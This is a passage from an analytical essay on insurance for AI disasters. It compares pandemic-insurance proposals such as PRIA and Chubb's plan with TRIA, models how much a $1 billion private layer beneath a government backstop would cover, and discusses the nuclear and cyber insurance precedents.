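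The scenarios also lack probabilities, which an insurer needs as much as the size of the loss. A fully insured $100 billion disaster adds $2 billion a year to expected claims if its yearly chance is 1 in 50, but only $100 million if the chance is 1 in 1,000. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a 1-in-200 year, and, considered alone, only the 1-in-50 disaster would increase that amount. Nobody has the evidence to say which probability is closer to the truth.

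## Whether a private layer matters beneath a government backstop

In May 2020, several states were considering whether to make insurers pay for closures that had already happened. That month, Carolyn Maloney, a congresswoman from New York, introduced a federal bill under which insurers would sell cover for future pandemics and the government would pay most of the claims. The insurers' trade groups and Chubb published rival plans that spring and summer. All three plans had the government pay most of the losses from a large pandemic, but they differed on whether insurers should pay any.

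### Three plans for the next pandemic

Under the *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2020* (PRIA), Maloney's bill, insurers could choose whether to join, but those that joined would have to offer pandemic cover in all their business-interruption policies, on much the same terms as their cover for other causes. The government would start paying once the health secretary had certified a public health emergency and the industry's insured losses from it had passed $250 million. Each insurer would first pay a deductible equal to 5% of its previous year's premiums. Above that, the government would pay 95% of the insurer's claims, until the industry's losses for the calendar year reached $750 billion. Losses above that cap would mostly go unpaid.

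An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $5 billion of claims from closed businesses would pay a deductible of $50 million and 5% of the other $4.95 billion. The total is just under $300 million, or 6% of the claims. The Federal Advisory Committee on Insurance's *Pandemic Response Revenue Replacement Mechanisms* (2020) estimated that the whole industry could pay at most $47.5 billion in a year, including $10 billion of deductibles. The true maximum is nearer $47 billion, because the 5% share applies only above the deductible. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation gave no figure for the deductibles because it took them to be 5% of premiums for pandemic cover alone. The advisory committee's reading is better, because the bill's definition includes most commercial property and casualty premiums.

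Chubb's *Pandemic Business Interruption Program* (2020) treats small and large firms separately. Both parts of the program would pay only if a pandemic met medical criteria set by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the president or the health department had declared an emergency, and a lockdown was in force. Firms with 500 or fewer employees would receive a fixed sum, typically three months' payroll, after a 14-day wait. Insurers would pay 6% of the first $250 billion, or $15 billion, and the government would pay the rest and all of the next $500 billion. Larger firms could insure up to $50 million of expenses each, and insurers would pay 5% of those claims, up to another $15 billion. Each $15 billion limit would double over time to $30 billion.

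The trade groups, including APCIA, wanted insurers to carry no risk. Their Business Continuity Protection Program would have had the Treasury sell cover to firms, through insurance agents, for up to 80% of payroll and other expenses over three months. The president would trigger payment by declaring a "viral emergency". The groups later added an optional second tier for larger businesses, in which participating insurers would pay 10% of the losses.

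The table compares the plans with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks and which Maloney used as her model.

| Scheme | Most that insurers could pay | Limit of the scheme | Insurers' share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIA (in force) | $56 billion | $100 billion | 56% |
| PRIA, 2020 | $47 billion | $750 billion | 6% |
| Chubb, small firms, first year | $15 billion | $750 billion | 2% |
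| Chubb, larger firms, first year | $15 billion | $400 billion | 4% |
| Trade groups, basic tier | Nothing | None | None |

Insurers would risk similar sums under TRIA and PRIA, but under PRIA they would pay for a much smaller share of the disaster. TRIA also requires the government to recover 140% of what it pays by adding surcharges to later policies, although the surcharges fall to zero for the largest attacks. PRIA had no surcharge.

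Some insurers disagreed with their trade groups. Executives at the insurers Chubb and Farmers and the broker Marsh argued that the industry could carry some pandemic risk. Zurich suggested letting insurers choose to keep 0%, 5% or 10% of the risk on each policy, with a higher commission for keeping more. Their choices would have revealed which customers they considered safe, but would also have left the government with all of the risk on the others.

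### What became of the plans

Maloney introduced a second bill of the same name four days after the first, with the same main terms, and it died in committee. She introduced another version in November 2021. According to Business Insurance's *Second version of PRIA introduced* (2021), the new bill made participation compulsory and dropped the deductible, so insurers would have paid only 5% of the losses. APCIA still objected, arguing that the private market could not insure global pandemic risk. ProPublica's *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2021* (2021) lists no major action on the bill after the day she introduced it. Chubb's plan and the trade groups' plan did not become law either.

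One reason may be that Congress had already shown it could pay afterwards. It had set up a programme of forgivable loans to small businesses within weeks, and by April 2021 the loans had reached $762 billion, slightly more than PRIA's annual cap. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation therefore saw only modest gains from arranging a scheme in advance. It preferred a small version of the trade groups' plan, which would pay firms during the first weeks of a pandemic while Congress designed something larger. It also doubted that Chubb's plan would add much, because a "trivial" contribution from insurers would leave the government in nearly the same position.

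In its press release *To protect businesses from pandemic risk* (2021), the Geneva Association disagreed about relief after the event, calling it probably the least effective of four models. Schanz rated the models against seven goals, three of which appear here.

| Model | Cover for businesses | Government's exposure | Incentive to reduce risk | What insurers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government sells insurance directly | Low to medium, unless compulsory | Medium to high | Medium | Sell policies and handle claims |
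| Government reinsures private insurers | Low | Medium to high | High | Pay the first losses and set prices |
| Compulsory social insurance | High, but with modest payments | Medium | Low | Nothing |
| Relief after the event | Medium to high | High | Low | Help to distribute the money |

PRIA and Chubb's plan belong in the second row, and the trade groups' basic tier belongs in the first. The ratings are Schanz's judgments, not measurements, and they come from an association of insurers. They still show a trade-off, with the private-layer model scoring highest on incentives but lowest on cover, because insurers that risk their own money may offer less cover or charge more.

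The high score for incentives is hard to accept for a pandemic. A restaurant can improve its ventilation or prepare to sell takeaway meals, but it can't stop a virus from spreading or a governor from closing dining rooms. And a discount for firms that prepare doesn't require private insurers to bear risk. Under Zurich's plan, the government would have set the price for small firms at 2% of the cover, or 1.5% for those that prepared. A restaurant that prepared would have paid $1,500 instead of $2,000 for $100,000 of cover, even if its insurer had passed the whole risk to the state.

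An AI developer has much more control over whether its models cause a disaster than an insured business has over whether a pandemic occurs. A private layer could therefore do more good beneath an AI backstop than beneath a pandemic one, even if it paid for an equally small part of the loss.

### What a $1 billion layer would carry

Suppose private insurers pay the first $1 billion of any AI disaster and the government pays the rest. The insurers would pay 10% of a $10 billion loss, but only 0.06% of a loss of $1.6 trillion, about the annual premiums of property and casualty insurers worldwide. The private layer would make little difference to the victims of the larger disaster.

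Over many years, the private layer could still pay a large share of the cost, because it contributes to every event and small events are usually more common than large ones. That share depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. Insurers often describe this with a *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that an event costs more than x is (m/x)ᵃ. Here m is the smallest loss and a is the *tail exponent*. A lower exponent means very large losses are more common.

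A layer that covers losses up to L pays, on average, this much per event:

m[1 + ((L/m)¹⁻ᵃ − 1)/(1 − a)]

When a is exactly 1, the formula becomes m[1 + ln(L/m)]. If the smallest event costs $100 million and the largest $1.6 trillion, the $1 billion layer pays an average of $330 million per event. Setting L to $1.6 trillion gives an average total loss of $1.07 billion per event, so the layer covers 31% of the average loss.

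| Tail exponent | Events above $1 billion | Average loss | Average paid by the layer | Layer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | $25.2 billion | $530 million | 2% |
| 1 | 10% | $1.07 billion | $330 million | 31% |
| 1.5 | 3% | $300 million | $240 million | 79% |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has enough records of AI disasters to estimate the exponent, and the losses may not follow a Pareto distribution at all. But the range shows that the size of the private layer alone is a poor guide to how much of the expected cost insurers would bear. Depending on the exponent, a $1 billion layer could cover nearly all of that cost or almost none of it. A much thicker layer would narrow the range only somewhat. If insurers paid the first $50 billion, they would bear 17%, 68% or 98% of the expected cost.

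The exponent also limits what a government could learn from the private price. Officials could not simply multiply what insurers charge for the first $1 billion to set a fee for everything above it, because the right multiple depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 1.5, the expected loss above the layer is about a quarter of the expected loss within it. With an exponent of 1 it is 2.2 times as large, and with 0.5 it is 46 times as large. Private insurers could help the government rank developers from safer to riskier, but the government would still need its own estimate of the worst cases.

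### How much reason the insurer has to look

The main argument for a private layer is that an insurer with money at risk will try to prevent losses. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that pooling does little for rare disasters, so an insurer that covers them can protect itself only by studying how they might happen, checking on its customers and insisting on safeguards. Trout thinks AI developers need this pressure because they are racing one another and because young companies tend to neglect unlikely dangers. He did the research before he joined an AI insurer. Chubb (2020) made the same point about pandemics, saying that "industry skin in the game" could help reduce the risk.

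An insurer can have a financial reason to inspect a developer even when it bears only a small share of the potential loss. For a rough test using the illustration above, suppose a developer has a 10% chance of an accident each year and inspections would halve that chance. With an exponent of 1, the inspections save society $53 million a year and the insurer about $17 million. With an exponent of 0.5, they save society $1.26 billion and the insurer $27 million. The insurer's share of the benefit is much smaller in the second case, but it saves more money because more of the accidents use up the whole layer.

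An insurer would therefore pay for $10 million of inspections in either case. It would not pay for a $200 million programme, which would be well worth having if the exponent were 0.5. The objection holds for expensive precautions but mostly not for cheap ones, provided that accidents are as likely as this example assumes. If the yearly chance of an accident were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, halving it would save the insurer less than $300,000, and the insurer would not pay even for the inspections.

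The example also assumes that inspections make accidents of every size less likely. Some precautions only stop a bad accident from becoming much worse. If a reliable way of shutting down a model limited a $1 trillion disaster to $10 billion, an insurer of the first $1 billion would pay $1 billion either way. An insurer that owed 5% of the whole loss, as under the 2021 version of PRIA, would save $49.5 billion. Sharing a percentage of the loss therefore gives the insurer a reason to limit the worst disasters, but it also exposes the insurer to them. With no cap, its 5% of $1 trillion would be $50 billion, slightly more than PRIA would have required from the entire American industry.

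Such a layer also has to do something that a deductible would not. A developer as rich as Anthropic could simply pay the first $1 billion itself. It would then have the same stake as an insurer, and it knows its own models better than any insurer could. Trout would presumably answer that the developer's own judgment needs checking. He warns that large technology companies may insure themselves through *captives*, insurers that they own, and that a captive isn't independent enough to restrain its parent. An insurer that covers several developers can also compare them, and it gains when one developer's safety research helps the others. For the richest developers, then, the layer's value is an outsider's judgment rather than the money, though a smaller developer might need both.

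If the government charges nothing for its share of the risk, the private premium gives the developer only part of the incentive to reduce that risk. Under Chubb's plan for small firms, for example, premiums would have paid only for the insurers' 6% share. A firm with $100,000 of cover and a 1% yearly chance of losing all of it has an expected loss of $1,000, of which the insurer's share is $60. Halving the risk would cut the expected loss by $500 but the firm's premium by only about $30 a year, before expenses and the cost of capital. Charging for the government's share, as Chubb proposed for larger firms, would restore most of the incentive but make the cover more expensive.

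A more ordinary argument for involving insurers is that they already employ people who assess losses. But the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation pointed out that insurers did not have enough specialists to examine millions of pandemic claims at once. Chubb conceded in *Essential components of a successful pandemic BI program* (2020) that adjusting claims one at a time doesn't suit small firms that need cash quickly, so it proposed fixed payments based on payroll, which a tax office could probably make just as well. Insurers' skills would be more useful after an AI accident, when someone has to work out what a model did and who lost money because of it.

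But an insurer spending mostly the government's money has less reason to be careful. If it overpays a restaurant by $10,000 and recovers 95% from the government, the mistake costs it $500. PRIA would have given the Treasury power to audit claims, so the government would have needed some expertise of its own in any case.

### Nuclear insurers and cyber insurers

American nuclear power is the best example of a private layer that came with real inspection. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, money for accident victims comes in three tiers. A pool of private insurers pays first, up to a fixed amount. If that runs out, the operators of every reactor in the country contribute, and together they provide far more than what the insurers pay. Beyond that, Congress has to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. The operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited,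 which covers some of the industry's other risks.

Trout describes how private nuclear insurers model accidents, rate the safety of plants and inspect them. In the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. Insurers had a strong reason to doubt that figure, because they would have charged far too little if they had believed it.

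Since then, serious incidents at American plants have become more than ten times rarer. Trout gives insurers a good part of the credit, but their share is hard to determine because a federal regulator was also inspecting the plants and could shut them down. The second tier also gave operators a reason to watch one another, since each would have to pay for the others' accidents. The nuclear record shows that a thin private layer can exist alongside serious inspection, but not that the layer led to the inspection. An AI backstop that copied only the first and third tiers would not make companies pay for one another's mistakes.

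Cyber insurance is the less encouraging example. CSIS finds that the market matured without building the means to verify customers' security, so insurers could charge for the risk but do little to reduce it. Trout is more hopeful, reporting that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires and have agreed to require certain protections, such as two-step login.

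Both accounts can be true, because a scan finds weaknesses visible from outside and reveals less about what happens within a company. An insurer of AI developers would need internal information, including tests of models that the public has never used. Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable although insurers price individual customers' risk poorly. He sees this as good news because premiums still rise with the size of a customer's business, which discourages reckless growth. But it also means that insurers can make money without verifying anything, and private insurers beneath an AI backstop could do the same.

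Liability insurers can also save money by winning lawsuits. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's expected claims, but the customer didn't learn how to prevent the next attack. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, to whom Trout is responding, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Trout accepts that they could be right and proposes laws that require disclosure and make developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault. Hiding evidence of negligence would then save an insurer much less, because liability wouldn't depend on it.

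The same problem could arise with the White House accord on internal controls that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers might sometimes refuse to cover a company's executives because of a safety problem reported under the accord. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, presents this as a way to give the voluntary agreement some force. It might do so, but executives who could lose their cover over a report would also have a reason to discourage reports.

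### The cover that exists now

A private layer of $1 billion for a single developer is still hypothetical. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to the Wall Street Journal article, and CSIS puts the highest limits among specialist AI policies at $25–50 million per customer. Even OpenAI has only about $300 million of cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in the market growing, but the limits that other insurers publish support his claim.

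In the illustration, every disaster costs at least $100 million, so a $50 million policy would pay its full limit each time. It would cover 0.2%, 5% or 17% of the expected loss, depending on the exponent.

Even a small policy can have some value as a check. Insurers often test a model in simulations before they agree to cover it, so a developer with a policy can show regulators and investors that an outside company has examined its model and was willing to risk money on it. The amount the insurer could lose limits how thoroughly it will examine the model. If Munich Re thought it had a 2% chance each year of paying $50 million, halving that chance would save it an average of $500,000 a year. That would pay for a good set of automated tests, but not for a team of engineers working inside the developer.

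Most insured AI risk gets even less scrutiny than that. According to the broker Aon, more than 90% of it is *silent cover*, meaning it falls under ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. An insurer that hasn't noticed a risk has no reason to inspect it. Excluding AI wouldn't help either, because the insurer would then have no stake in the risk. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Marsh, a broker that earns more when there is cover to sell, told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

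### Calls for an AI backstop

With so little cover for sale, some people in the industry have asked the federal government to backstop AI liability, the Wall Street Journal article reports. Trout and colleagues include a government backstop among their remedies for the largest disasters. CSIS proposes a more detailed design, in which Congress would "prepare—but stage—" a layered backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, for correlated losses that private insurers can't absorb.

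A backstop could bring private insurers back, as TRIA did for terrorism cover. An insurer that knows it can lose no more than $1 billion on a developer may sell cover it would otherwise refuse. The private layer might then exist only because of the backstop, and the government would in effect be paying for any inspection the insurers did.

The content of the inspection therefore matters. TRIA's programme requires insurers to model terrorist attacks, and Trout thinks a similar exercise for AI would be cheap and useful, because insurers price disasters much better when they have thought about them. CSIS would rely less on insurers to investigate the risks themselves, and proposes a national database of AI incidents and government licences for independent organisations that check companies' safeguards against agreed standards. Insurers could use the results to set prices, and the government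 could use them to set its charge for the backstop.

Independent inspectors would also weaken the case for a private layer, since they could do much of the checking that insurers would otherwise do. But AI companies would probably choose and pay their inspectors, as they do their auditors, and an inspector that wants to keep a client may be lenient. An insurer has a reason to be strict, because it risks losing up to $1 billion of its own money if it passes a dangerous developer.
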